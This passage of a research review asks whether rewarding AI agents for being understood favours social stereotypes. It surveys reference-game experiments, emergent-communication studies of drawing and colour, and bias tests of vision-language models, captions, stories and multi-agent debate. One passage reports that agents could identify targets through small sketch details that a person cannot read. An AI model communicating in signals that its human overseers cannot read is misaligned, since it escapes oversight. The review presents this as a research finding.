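A similar experiment gave a much worse result for pairs of models. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of baskets, which have no obvious names. One partner described 12 baskets in order, and the other had to find them among 16. They played four rounds, and the same partner described each time. Pairs of people improved from 80 percent accuracy to over 90, while two copies of GPT-5.2 started at about 92 percent and fell to 77.

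Accuracy fell fastest when GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, starting at 85 percent and dropping about 15 points per round. GPT-5.2 kept adding new words to descriptions that should have become familiar, and it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so part of the drop was unrelated to labels. Some people asked it questions at first and then gave up. When the person described the baskets instead, the pairs had the lowest first-round accuracy of all and didn't improve.

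The two experiments may disagree about pairs of models partly because they allowed different amounts of reasoning. Zeng and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning to keep its replies fast, while Jones and colleagues allowed GPT-5 a little. When Zeng's team turned reasoning on, pairs of GPT-5.2 finished at 92 to 100 percent, though the team ran at most two games per setting. In the same small follow-up, pairs of GPT-5.2 and a model from another company finished at between 8 and 63 percent, which fits the idea that a partner that interprets things the same way helps.

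Even when two models agree on their words, they may not have learned them from each other. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*. They had 45 GPT-5 pairs play a tangram game and compared them with recordings of 42 human pairs. They then created false pairs by matching rounds in which different pairs had described the same shape at about the same stage. The partners in a false pair both had experience with the shape but had never talked to each other.

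Among people, about one in five turns contained wording the partners shared, and the odds of this were nearly seven times higher for real partners than for false ones. For GPT-5, 98 percent of turns did, whether the partners were real or false. Its descriptions appeared to match because any copy of GPT-5 would have described the shape in much the same way.

This test could have missed some influence of shared history, because GPT-5 used about 59 words or pieces of words per turn, and two descriptions that long will almost always have something in common. The change in length is more informative. When people described a piece for the second time, they cut their description from 29 words to 15, while GPT-5 went from 72 to 69. Wang and colleagues set no penalty for length, and they suggest that training on success alone may explain why models behave like this.

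For an agent like GPT-5, then, repeated interaction may do little to change the first guess. If it described a nurse in a stereotyped way on Monday, it might well do the same on Friday, whoever it was talking to. But its long descriptions would include many other details, so the technician could find the right person without relying on the stereotype. An agent trained to be brief would drop some of those details. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both date from 2025, and newer models may adapt better.

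### Labels spread to new targets

A label two partners have agreed on can also affect how they describe things they have never discussed. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, each of the 302 participants first described 20 tangrams alone. They then played a reference game in pairs with 10 different tangrams, and afterward described the original 20 again. Each tangram in the game resembled two of the original ones, so if a pair settled on "man" for one walking figure, they might then use it for another.

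After the game, partners' descriptions of tangrams they hadn't discussed were more alike than before. The increase was small, and much of it also appeared for tangrams resembling ones the partners had discussed only once, so some of it probably came from picking up each other's general style. But the more a new tangram resembled one from the game, the more similarly people described the two.

If labels for people spread in the same way, a technician who has learned that a female figure means one nurse might expect it to fit the next woman who joins the ward. The partners would then have to correct the label again for each new colleague it didn't fit. A cue that identifies one person, such as a green lanyard, could also spread, leading someone to assume that everyone wearing one is a nurse, but the hospital can at least control who wears them.

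The experiment also compared tangrams that most people name the same way, such as one that looks like a dog, with tangrams that people see differently. The easily named ones led to shorter descriptions, faster responses and fewer mistakes. But partners' descriptions became more alike by about the same amount for both kinds, so partners still agreed more on the easily named ones at the end. If a social stereotype makes some people easy to name, it could give them a similar advantage.

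### When the stereotype is about the partner

The tangram and basket experiments don't show whether people give up social stereotypes as they interact. Koch, Tyborowska and colleagues (2024) tested this with a stereotype about age in *Integrating stereotypes and factual evidence in interpersonal communication*. They had 95 Dutch seventeen-year-olds guide a partner to a hidden acorn by moving a bird around a grid, without using words. The teenagers believed they were taking turns with an adult and a five-year-old. In fact, one person played both parts without knowing which was which, so the "child" was as capable as the adult.

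The teenagers left the bird on the acorn's square 32 milliseconds (about 3 percent) longer for the child, as if to make the point more clearly. The difference was greatest early on and faded over the 40 turns, as the teenagers saw that the child understood them just as well. The pairs found the acorn about 90 percent of the time, so the teenagers noticed this without a string of failures.

This is direct evidence that interaction can weaken a social stereotype, though the effect was tiny and varied a lot from person to person. The stereotype was also about the listener's ability, whereas the hospital agent's is about the person it is describing. And the teenagers could watch every move their partner made, while an agent that describes a nurse to a technician may learn only whether the pump arrived.

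People can also steer a conversation so that evidence against a stereotype never comes up. In *Stereotypical Questions* (Beukeboom, Burgers and colleagues, 2023), people saw a picture of someone and imagined talking to them. They were more likely to choose topics that fit the stereotype of the person's gender or age, and they worded their questions to fit it too. For instance, someone might ask a woman whether she often bakes, but ask a man whether he ever does. A person who asks only about stereotypical topics is unlikely to hear about interests that don't fit the stereotype. However, the experiments covered only first questions to imagined partners, so they can't show what happens later in a conversation.

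An agent may get even less correction than a person would. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites research by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI. The people who gave up on questioning GPT-5.2 about baskets may have reacted the same way. If a technician who gets a confusing message just asks a colleague where the nurse is, the pump will arrive and the agent will count its message as a success.

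### What keeps a first guess in place

In the tangram games Jones's team ran, most speakers reused more of their last description of a figure if it had worked. Only GPT-5 describing figures to a person showed no detectable difference. With the human-like prompt, GPT-5 also began to reuse what had worked.

A simple example shows how this habit could affect a stereotype. Suppose each of 100 agents works with one technician and delivers to one nurse, and 10 of the nurses are men. Every agent starts with the female figure from the earlier example, which a technician reads correctly 92 percent of the time when the nurse is a woman and 22 percent when the nurse is a man. An agent keeps the figure if its first delivery works and switches to the three-stroke tool if it doesn't. Once a sign has worked, the technician keeps reading it correctly.

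After the first delivery, the tool keeps the stereotyped female figure where it worked, for 83 of the women and 2 of the men, and replaces it where it failed, for the other 7 women and 8 men. Soon almost every delivery arrives, so the developers can't tell from the success rate that most of the men have a sign that takes three strokes, while most of the women have one that takes a single stroke.

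Deliveries to the men also fail again whenever a technician leaves. *From partners to populations* notes that partners don't necessarily carry their conventions over to new partners, so an agent that goes back to the female figure for each newcomer will again fail on the first delivery to nearly four in five of the men.

It is an inference that agents would use social stereotypes in this way, because the games with AI speakers used photographs, shapes, baskets and household objects, and nobody measured social stereotyping in them. The games support the more general claim that partners coordinate better when they start with the same associations. This arguably makes social stereotypes especially useful to an agent. People and GPT-5 often associate a tangram with different things, but a model trained on human text has learned many of the stereotypes people know, so a stereotype may be one of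 the few associations an agent reliably shares with a stranger.

But people at a desk are much easier to describe than tangrams, because they have hair, glasses and lanyards, which both partners can see and already have words for. The trained speaker in the photograph games did well with ordinary words like these. An agent that can see the lanyard needs a stereotype only if it is shorter or a newcomer is more likely to understand it.

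The disagreement is therefore about the first few messages. If a visible detail works as well as the stereotype at the first meeting and takes no more effort to convey, an agent has no incentive to start with the stereotype, and repetition will fix the detail in place instead. If the stereotype works better at first, the partners will probably keep it for everyone it fits, and replace it for the others only if the agent gets feedback that its messages failed.

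## Do agents that invent their own signals arrive at human prototypes?

People and language models share many associations from the start, so when an agent uses a stereotype with a person, it is hard to tell whether the reward favored the stereotype or both partners already had it. Experiments on emergent communication help separate these explanations because the agents start without a language and develop signals by playing communication games with each other. If these agents arrived at human prototypes on their own, rewarding success would be enough to produce them.

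Agents that invent their own signals mostly don't arrive at human prototypes. Their signals come closer to human ones when the experiment includes people or a model of how people see, or when the distinctions people make are also useful in the game.

### How agents invent a signal

The usual setup is a reference game, which descends from Lewis's work on convention. One neural network, the sender, sees a target, such as a photograph, and sends a message. A second network, the receiver, sees several candidates and tries to pick the target. The messages mean nothing at first, so the receiver can only guess. When a guess is right, training makes the sender more likely to use that message for that target, and the receiver more likely to pick that target when it gets the message. Over many thousands of games, these lucky guesses build up into a shared code.

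The reward doesn't favor codes that people would understand. With 10 targets and 10 symbols, there are 10 × 9 × ... × 1 = 3,628,800 ways to give each target its own symbol, and all of them allow perfect success. Two agents that used a snowflake for "nurse" would get the same reward as two that used a nurse's cap.

Influential versions of this game for neural networks appeared in 2017, and the main results on drawing and color date from 2021. These results reveal little about what current models can do. But those small networks had learned much less from people than today's language models have, so the effect of the reward is easier to see. Later work has corrected some of the early conclusions and added language models and human partners.

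### Drawings that only machines could read

Drawing games are a good test because a drawing can look like what it stands for, and anyone can try to read it. In *Learning to Draw* (Mihai and Hare, 2021), a sender copied a photograph using 20 straight black lines, and a receiver had to find the photograph among 100. Both agents processed pictures with VGG16, a vision network already trained to sort photographs into human-labeled categories.

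The receiver scored each photograph on how well it matched the sketch, and training reduced

game loss = sum over the other photographs of max(0, 1 − target's score + other photograph's score)

This loss is zero once the target's score is at least one point higher than every other photograph's. It depends only on the scores, so it doesn't directly constrain what the sketch looks like.

The agents learned to play well, but to people their sketches looked like random sets of lines. The researchers therefore added a second loss, which compares the sketch with the photograph inside the vision network:

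perceptual loss = Σ_l (w_l / n_l) × Σ_i ‖ S_l,i − P_l,i ‖²

Here S_l,i and P_l,i are lists of numbers that describe how layer *l* of the network responds to the sketch and the photograph at position *i*. The layer has n_l positions, and w_l is its weight in the total. The loss falls as the network's response to the sketch becomes more like its response to the photograph. When the researchers used only one layer at a time, the drawings stayed unrecognizable with either of the two earliest layers they had selected, but had more structure with each of the three later layers.

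A follow-up, *Shared Visual Representations of Drawing for Communication* (Mihai and Hare, 2021), replaced VGG16 with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. It also tested another loss, which compares the photograph with randomly cropped and tilted copies of the sketch. In both studies, six people tried to match each sketch to one of 10 photographs.

| Vision network and training | Receiver agent finds the photograph | People find the photograph | People choose the right category |
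|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, success only | 100% | 8% | 15% |
| VGG16, with perceptual loss | 93% | 38% | 56% |
| CLIP, success only | 93% | 6% | 16% |
| CLIP, with perceptual loss | 97% | 45% | 63% |
| CLIP, with cropped and tilted copies | 97% | 63% | 83% |

People shown sketches by agents that had learned from success alone did no better than guessing. Practice barely helped, as another six people who were told the right answer after every choice still found only 14 percent of the photographs from these sketches. The pilot was small, with six people playing 30 games per setting, but the differences were large.

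Giving the agents CLIP, a better model of human perception, made no difference by itself. When agents with CLIP were rewarded only for success, people found the photograph 6 percent of the time. The sketches became readable only when the training used CLIP to score them.

With VGG16, the perceptual loss reduced the receiver agent's success by about 7 points, while people's success rose by 30. Suppose a developer has to choose between these two senders, and a share *q* of the messages will go to people and the rest to the receiver agent. The readable sketches succeed more often overall when

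38.3*q* + 93.3(1 − *q*) > 8.3*q* + 100(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 0.18

So the readable signals would be the better choice even if people received only a fifth of the messages. A developer who tested the sender only with the other agent would choose the unreadable signals.

The sketches showed what kind of thing was in the photograph much better than they showed which photograph it was. Mihai and Hare had CLIP name the category of each sketch. With a CLIP-based sender, CLIP was right 9 percent of the time after training on success alone and 96 percent after training with the perceptual loss. Because the sender also used CLIP, this test was not fully independent, but people's choices followed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the game doesn't require object categories and that the categories are a side effect of the perceptual loss.

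If a vision network had learned from pictures in which most nurses were women, a loss of this kind might push an agent to draw the nurse icon as a woman, even if the receiver didn't need that detail. A stereotype could then enter through a term that developers add to make messages readable. Nobody tested this in the drawing games.

### A category or an individual

The task also changed what the agents drew. In one version of Mihai and Hare's game, the receiver had to find a different photograph of the same kind of object the sender had seen, such as another airplane. The sketches became more like symbols for whole categories. Sketches within a category varied more when the receiver had to find the exact photograph the sender had seen.

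The researchers also trained agents on photographs of faces, where knowing the category doesn't help because every candidate is a face. The agents almost always succeeded. When their vision network relied more on shape than texture, the sketches showed the direction of the head, the hairstyle, and features such as glasses and headwear. Glasses and headwear are individuating cues. Hairstyle could be one too, or it could be a cue to gender, but the researchers didn't examine which.

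In another test, the researchers replaced the perceptual loss with one that made every sketch look like the same picture of a dog. The agents could still tell each other which face they meant by varying how they drew the dog, though less reliably. A sketch can therefore look like one thing to a person while another agent reads something different from its small details. For example, a hospital agent could draw a female figure for every nurse and identify each nurse by the angle of the figure's arm. Another agent might find the right nurse every time, but the technician would see only a woman.

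### How a giraffe becomes a neck

*Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) studies how drawings turn into symbols. It introduces the idea with an example of two people who gradually reduce a drawing of a rooster to its crown. The sender in the study had learned to draw from human sketches before the game began, so it already had human material to simplify.

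The sender drew five strokes at a time. After each batch, the receiver could choose a photograph or wait for more. The reward for a correct choice after *t* waits was 0.85^*t*, so it fell from 1 to 0.85 after one wait and 0.72 after two. This gave the agents a reason to put the most useful strokes first. By the end of training, they succeeded 98 percent of the time on familiar photographs, nearly always after the first five strokes. A pair whose sender couldn't change its way of drawing succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time but needed more than twice as many strokes.

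The sketches of rabbits came to emphasize the long ears, and those of giraffes the long neck. In one photograph a giraffe has lowered its head, but the sender still drew an exaggerated vertical stroke for the neck. The stroke helps tell a giraffe from other animals, though it describes this particular giraffe poorly. Bordalo and colleagues' model predicts much the same for social groups, where the features that come to mind are those that set a group apart.

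The sketches also became easier to sort. A vision network trained on a sample of them categorized new sketches more accurately than a network trained the same way on the original photographs. But with photographs of unfamiliar kinds of things, the agents' success fell to 39 percent, and they used nearly four batches of strokes instead of one. People also go back to longer messages with a new partner, when their short ones no longer work.

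Of the drawing experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the idea that rewarding understanding selects stereotypes. It started with human material and penalized delay, and the agents kept whatever distinguished a category fastest. But giraffes really do have long necks, and the experiment didn't include a widely held false belief. The researchers also judged the final sketches with vision networks, so the experiment can't show whether agents would learn to use such a belief with people.

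### Efficient color words

Color is the best-known case of agents without human words developing something like a human vocabulary. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) used 330 color chips from a survey of 110 languages. A sender agent saw one chip and sent one of 1,024 meaningless words to a receiver agent, which had to pick that chip from two.

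The researchers judged each vocabulary by how well it balanced accuracy and complexity. Complexity is the information in bits that a word carries about the speaker's intended meaning, and accuracy is the information it carries about the actual color. The best vocabularies for a given balance minimize

complexity − β × accuracy

where a larger β puts more weight on accuracy. A single word for every color would be as simple as possible but useless, while a separate word for each chip would be accurate but hard to manage.

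Human languages come close to the best possible balance between accuracy and complexity, and so did the agents' languages, although nothing in training explicitly penalized complexity. In one version of the game, the best pair succeeded 98.8 percent of the time using 2.7 bits, while the simplest perfect system the researchers built for that version needed 3.75 bits. They traced the agents' simplicity to separate words, because vocabularies became more complex, and eventually inefficient, when the agents could send more continuous signals. So a limited channel can favor a few broad categories even if developers don't penalize length.

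But an efficient vocabulary can still be unlike any human one. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial vocabularies by placing the centers of the color categories at random. All were highly efficient and tended to be more efficient than the human ones, yet 38 percent were clearly unlike the vocabulary of any language in the survey.

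Carlsson and colleagues got closer to human vocabularies by having each generation of agents learn from 300 examples produced by the previous one, and then play the game. Communication alone produced a less clear match. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022) reports that matching the color words of each human language required gradually adjusting the pressure on complexity. Efficiency therefore narrows the range of likely vocabularies, but some other factor must select the human ones.

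Part of any match with human prototypes may be built into the games. Chaabouni and colleagues and Carlsson and colleagues gave their agents no human words, but both groups represented colors in a coordinate system designed to approximate human vision, in which colors that look alike to people are close together.

### When success pulls agents away from people

The result was less human-like when agents were trained on photographs of everyday scenes. In *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024) trained 270 pairs of agents to tell apart two things in the same photograph, such as two baseball players. They compared the agents' words with the names English speakers had given the same things, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no match.

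Agents rewarded only for choosing correctly did so 95 percent of the time, but scored 0.84 on this scale, where lower means closer to English. The closest match, 0.55, came from agents rewarded for choosing correctly, keeping the vocabulary simple, and having the receiver reconstruct the sender's internal picture of the target. The third goal carried nearly all the weight. These agents chose correctly only 72 percent of the time.

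The agents' match to English improved to 0.45 when the researchers counted only typical members of each category. For less typical members, the agents seem to have invented extra words that English doesn't have. This fits the earlier finding that speakers say more about a blue banana than a yellow one. It also suggests that prototypes can matter to agents that have never seen a human word. But the agents' vision network had learned from labeled photographs, so human categories may have had some influence.

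The most direct evidence comes from agents that started with human words. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) trained agents on about 12,400 examples of people naming colors, then rewarded them for communicating successfully with each other. Accuracy rose from 87 to 94 percent, but the average distance between the agents' prototype for a word and the human one, measured in the same kind of color space, rose from 10 to 40. The agents still used words such as "green," but for scattered colors that a person wouldn't group together.

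Training for success alone thus moved these agents away from human prototypes, even though they had started near them. This was possible because both partners were machines and could change together. Many of the new meanings would have failed with a person who expects "green" to mean green.

The drift was smaller when the agents had seen more examples of rare words. When the researchers duplicated examples until each word had at least 200, the distance after the games was 27 instead of 40. They explain that rewarding success tends to strengthen whatever works early on, so broader categories can absorb rare words. A model that had rarely seen male nurses described might similarly lose what it had learned about them, although color words are only a loose comparison.

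### What the agents have to tell apart

Agents can also develop a human-like preference because it is useful for their task. Young children who learn a new word for an object usually assume that it applies to other objects of the same shape, rather than the same color. Portelance, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *The Emergence of the Shape Bias Results from Communicative Efficiency*, tested whether agents would develop a similar preference. They used 320 objects that differed in shape, color, material and size, and a vision network trained without human labels.

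When the researchers chose the objects in each game at random, the agents' signals mostly reflected color. As more games offered objects that differed only in shape, the signals came to reflect shape instead. The agents with the strongest shape bias played 40 percent of their games with such objects. When later generations learned from these agents but played only games with randomly chosen objects, the bias disappeared within 14 generations. The bias lasted if the games continued to require it.

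The same mechanism could produce a social stereotype without any human believing it. Here is an invented example. A sender's signal means "nurse," and a receiver has to find the nurse in a photograph of one nurse and one surgeon in identical scrubs. In the training photographs, 90 percent of the nurses and 30 percent of the surgeons are women. A receiver that always picks the woman, and guesses when both people are of the same gender, succeeds with probability

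0.9 × 0.7 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.80

That is much better than the 50 percent the receiver would get by guessing, so training would favor it. The receiver would find 85 percent of the female nurses and 35 percent of the male ones. If half of each group were women, gender would not help. If every nurse wore a green lanyard, the receiver could do better by looking for the lanyard.

The result here depends on who appears in the photographs, and no technician's beliefs are involved, unlike in the nurse icon example. The signal itself could be a snowflake. The stereotype would be in how the receiver interprets it, so a developer who inspected only the signals would miss it.

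### Languages shaped by people and models

A human partner can make an invented language more human-like. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) compared 15 pairs of people, 15 simulated pairs in which the language model Llama 3 70B played both partners, and 15 pairs of one person and the model. Each player learned nonsense words, such as "pikuku," for pictures that varied in shape, color and number. The partners then took turns naming a picture for the other to pick out of four, and they could change the words as they went.

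Pairs of people improved from 52 to 80 percent correct over four rounds. Mixed pairs, each a person and a model, got about 66 percent correct. When models made their own languages, they used longer words than people did and reused them more. Distinct words made up 62 percent of the models' labels in the final test, compared with 84 percent of people's. In both word length and reuse, the mixed pairs' languages were closer to people's than to models'. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model was the more flexible partner.

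In the tangram games with GPT-5, by contrast, the model often failed to adopt people's short names. One difference is that those names depended on seeing the same thing in a picture, whereas nonsense words don't. Llama also learned only from the examples in its prompt, without further training, so its result shows how it adapted during a game, not what it would learn from a reward.

An agent that adapts to a person's preferences could also pick up that person's stereotypes, but experiments with colored shapes can't show this. None of these experiments tested for social stereotypes, although some of the photographs showed people. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) comes a little closer by applying the same trade-off used for color words to words for relatives, which sort people into groups. But calling someone an aunt states a family relationship and needn't involve any belief about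 what aunts are like.

The signals the hospital agent learns therefore depend heavily on who receives its messages in training. If the receiver is another agent that learns alongside it, the two could settle on signals that a technician wouldn't understand. If the receiver is a person, the agent has to use signals that fit that person's expectations. A language model as receiver would fall somewhere in between, since it could reward a stereotyped message even if no person took part in training.

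## Do AI systems use social stereotypes when a message is unclear or must say more?

The agents in the drawing and color games had little chance to pick up social stereotypes, and nobody checked whether they did. Other studies have looked directly for social stereotypes in models trained on human text and pictures, and found many, especially when a model has to interpret something unclear or fill in missing details. But none of these studies trained a model to be understood, so they show which stereotypes a model might have before such training, but not how the training would affect them.

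### Unclear questions

If a photograph shows three men and someone asks "What is the man holding?", a careful listener will ask which man, or answer for all three. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) takes up a problem that Testoni, Plank and Fernández raised in December 2024 with RACQUET, a dataset of such questions. The models that Testoni's team tested usually picked one person and answered as if the question were clear, acknowledging the ambiguity in only a minority of cases. In the part of the dataset where a social stereotype could be used to choose between the people, the models' answers mostly followed the stereotype.

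In these tests the model is the listener, like the technician who has to work out who "the nurse" is. Developers often use a model as the listener in training too, as in the photograph games, and its stereotypes can then pass to the speaker. If the listener model interprets "the nurse" as the woman, the speaker is rewarded for using the words that way. If it responds with "Which one?" instead, the speaker earns no reward until it adds a detail like the lanyard.

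Newer models still tend to guess. Riedler and colleagues tested three open models, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2, on 300 ambiguous questions about pictures. The models almost never asked which person or thing a question referred to unless the prompt told them to. When told to ask if a question was unclear, Qwen3-VL did so 44 percent of the time. On a second dataset, the models did somewhat better at a different strategy, giving an answer for each person the question could refer to. All three models are small, and larger ones may behave differently. Riedler and colleagues didn't use the RACQUET dataset or measure stereotypes, and no one appears to have published a repeat of RACQUET's stereotype test on newer models.

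### Guessing from a picture

A picture can also be unclear when it shows only one person. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, made more than 800 images of people at work, hiding their faces and any other signs of gender, and showed them to four open models. When asked what the person was doing, three models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, and called 80 percent of the delivery drivers men. The researchers then asked the models to guess, in one word, whether each person was male or female.

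| Occupation | Women among US workers | Guesses of "female," lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 0% |
| Florist | 66% | 12–18% |
| Nurse | 87% | 42–67% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 3–12% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 3–28% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 60–88% |

The models labeled at least 88 percent of hairdressers as men, so they weren't simply applying stereotypes about jobs. Someone who did that would call most hairdressers women, and would usually be right. When one model was prompted to reason aloud about a florist, its reasoning mentioned that people associate flower shops with women, but its answer was still "male". The researchers compare this to the human habit of assuming that a generic person is a man.

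A reward for being understood probably didn't create this habit of defaulting to men, because the habit would often cause misunderstandings. If people picture a hairdresser as a woman, an agent that shares their expectation is understood more often than one that assumes a man.

To trace the source, Marin-Llobet and colleagues converted a model's internal representation of each part of an image into a form they could compare with words. They then found the 20 closest words from a balanced list that included "mother" and "boy," and subtracted the share of male words from the share of female words to get a score between −1 and 1. Images of florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers scored toward female midway through the network, but most of that association was gone by the last layer, while male associations remained.

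One of the models, Qwen2-VL, showed a milder version of the same pattern before it was trained to follow instructions. The researchers conclude that the imbalance arose during the model's original training and that later training strengthened it. Later rewards are therefore unlikely to be the origin, though the researchers made this comparison for only one model. They leave open why the default is male. They argue that a surplus of men in the training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the pattern also held for occupations that the data doesn't consistently portray as male.

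Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink also more than doubled the female signal inside Qwen2-VL. So an agent that avoided drawing female figures might still suggest a woman through color, at least to a listener like this model.

Small changes to the pictures can greatly change scores from such tests. Hirota (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, reports that hiding a tenth of the objects or slightly blurring the backgrounds could shift a model's gender-bias score by up to 175 percent. But Marin-Llobet and colleagues got similar results with real photographs of nurses and construction workers, so their main finding doesn't depend on generated images.

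### Longer captions

The argument that rewarding AI systems for being understood favors stereotypes depends on stereotyped messages being short. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) found more gender bias in longer messages. The study compared short captions that people had written for photographs in the COCO collection with three sets of longer captions that language models had expanded or written from scratch.

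They measured bias by how easily a computer program could tell from a caption whether the picture showed a woman or a man. The program can't see words such as "woman" and "he," so it has to rely on the rest of the description. Roughly,

bias score = accuracy with the captions being tested − accuracy with human captions

in percentage points. If the captions for women keep mentioning pink dresses, the program guesses well and the score is high. The researchers also trained a captioning model on each set and scored the captions it wrote for new photographs.

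| Captions used | Average length in tokens | Objects in the picture that captions name | Bias score | Bias score of a model trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, by people | 11 | 43% | 0 | 5.5 |
| CapsFusion | 17 | 45% | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| FuseCap | 40 | 59% | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166 | 62% | 17.4 | 14.3 |

The human captions score zero for bias by definition because they set the standard. Among the other sets, bias was more closely related to the share of objects the captions named than to their length. ShareGPT4V's captions are four times as long as FuseCap's but name only slightly more objects and score only slightly higher for bias. Hirota and colleagues report an almost perfect correlation between bias and the share of objects named, but a correlation across four sets of captions isn't strong evidence of a general rule.

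The same difference appeared in the models' captions, which scored much higher after training on FuseCap or ShareGPT4V than after training on COCO. The models' captions were usually more biased than the captions they were trained on, though those from the model trained on ShareGPT4V scored slightly lower.

A caption can get a high score without being unfair. Suppose each detail in a caption points to the right gender 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. A program that guesses the gender from one detail will be right 60 percent of the time, but if it uses nine details and goes with the majority, it will be right 73 percent of the time. The score rises by 13 points, although every detail may be true and none is more stereotyped than before. Some of the bias in the longer captions could therefore come simply from describing more of what is there.

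Some of the extra detail was false. About 21 percent of ShareGPT4V's captions mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the picture, and 2.5 percent got the person's gender wrong. The researchers suspect that the language models added stereotypes of their own as they expanded the captions. The captions also described pictures of women and men differently, but not always in a stereotyped way. ShareGPT4V was much more likely to mention a handbag when the picture showed a man, much as people tend to mention what is unusual.

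These results complicate the argument about efficiency, because stereotypes can come from the writer of a long message as well as from a listener filling the gaps in a short one. Removing the penalty for strokes or words would therefore not guarantee fewer stereotypes, since an agent with room to say more might add details that it only expects to be true.

A reward for success would discourage such details only if they led listeners to the wrong person. Suppose the agent writes "the nurse in pink scrubs" when the nurse is a woman in blue and the only other person at the desk is a man in blue. Many technicians would still go to the woman, so the agent would earn its reward for a false and stereotyped description. The same description would fail if another woman, dressed in pink, were standing there. The models in this study weren't rewarded for helping a listener find the right picture, and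 their developers wanted rich descriptions.

### Stories

A story requires the writer to make up even more. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 recent models write more than 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave a situation, such as finding a job, and one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and the model made up the rest. The researchers then looked for pairs of traits that appeared together at least twice as often as they would if unrelated.

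The researchers found 784 such pairs when they pooled the languages, and a panel of 247 people in the UK rated 118 of them as reinforcing harmful stereotypes. All 23 models tended to give characters with low incomes only a basic education, and to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts. Even the least biased models produced 20 to 30 harmful pairs. Every model also produced some pairs that it rated as harmful when asked, so recognizing a stereotype doesn't stop a model from using it.

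Some of these pairs reflect real differences between groups. People with low incomes, for example, have less education on average, but a model that keeps repeating the connection may still strengthen the stereotype. The models also differed in ways that data alone may not explain. GPT-5.4 made about 60 percent of its main characters women, while GPT-5 Mini, from the same company, made about 60 percent men.

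Le Jeune and colleagues point out that recent models do very well on older bias tests, which mostly ask them to choose between given answers or complete set sentences. A developer who relied on those tests could approve a hospital agent that avoids stereotypes in multiple-choice questions but uses them when writing staff profiles. But nobody had to identify anyone from these stories, so they don't show whether the stereotypes would help or hurt an agent that depended on being understood.

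### When agents talk to each other

Stereotypes can also spread when several agents work on the same question. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave groups of four agents questions about people from different social groups. The questions didn't contain enough information to answer, so the right choice was always some version of "unknown," and the other two choices were stereotypes. Each agent answered alone, then read the others' answers and reasons and could change its own, for up to four rounds.

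The researchers told some agents to represent particular social groups, and in one setting those groups had conflicting interests. They also told the agents to cooperate, debate or compete. The table shows how often no agent gave a stereotyped final answer, for GPT-4.1-mini on one set of questions.

| Setting | Conflicting groups | Other groups | No group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 86% | 92% | 93% |
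| Four agents cooperating | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| Four agents debating | 78% | 88% | 93% |
| Four agents competing | 27% | 72% | 87% |

The comparison with a single agent puts groups at a disadvantage, because one stereotyped answer out of four makes a group fail. If four agents each independently avoided stereotypes 86 percent of the time, all four would succeed only about 56 percent of the time. The groups that cooperated or debated did much better than that. Competing agents from conflicting groups did far worse than independent mistakes would produce, so the instructions or the discussion must have added stereotypes.

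Nguyen and colleagues also compared the number of agents giving stereotyped answers after each round with the number at the start. With a GPT model, the number more than doubled when agents with conflicting groups cooperated or debated. These settings started with fewer stereotyped answers, but the answers spread further once they appeared. Most of the spread happened in the first round. The researchers think this is because the agents already shared many stereotypes and could quickly agree on them.

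Similarly, students in the experiments by Ruscher and colleagues concentrated on stereotypical details when they needed to reach a consensus about someone. But cooperating agents still ended up with fewer stereotyped answers than competing ones, which tended to defend their own group and make more extreme claims. Limiting which answers agents could read reduced stereotyping further. With a larger Llama model, groups of five cooperating agents avoided stereotypes 71 percent of the time when every agent could read all the others' answers, and 84 percent when each could read only its neighbors' in a chain.

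These agents did not learn from a reward. They were also trying to agree on an answer or win an argument rather than get a particular meaning across. An agent can persuade three others to choose a stereotype without helping them identify anyone.

Agents can also spread generalizations about people as a whole. *How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) found that most of the evaluative generalizations agents made about humans on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were about competence, and that most of these were negative.

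### Stereotyping the user

An agent rewarded for being understood has to form some idea of its listener, and that idea can be a stereotype. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested this with 14,000 simulated conversations in which a user asked three small open models for advice on topics such as food, drinks and hobbies. Some topics fit a stereotype of the user's age, gender, race or social class, and others were neutral.

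The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which group the model had assigned the user to. After six rounds on topics that people associate with Asians, the classifier for Google's Gemma 2 identified the user as Asian 99 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 25 percent and zero. The user never mentioned race in any of these conversations.

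Even when users told the model their gender at the start, the classifier for Llama got it wrong up to 39 percent of the time if they then talked about hobbies associated with another gender.

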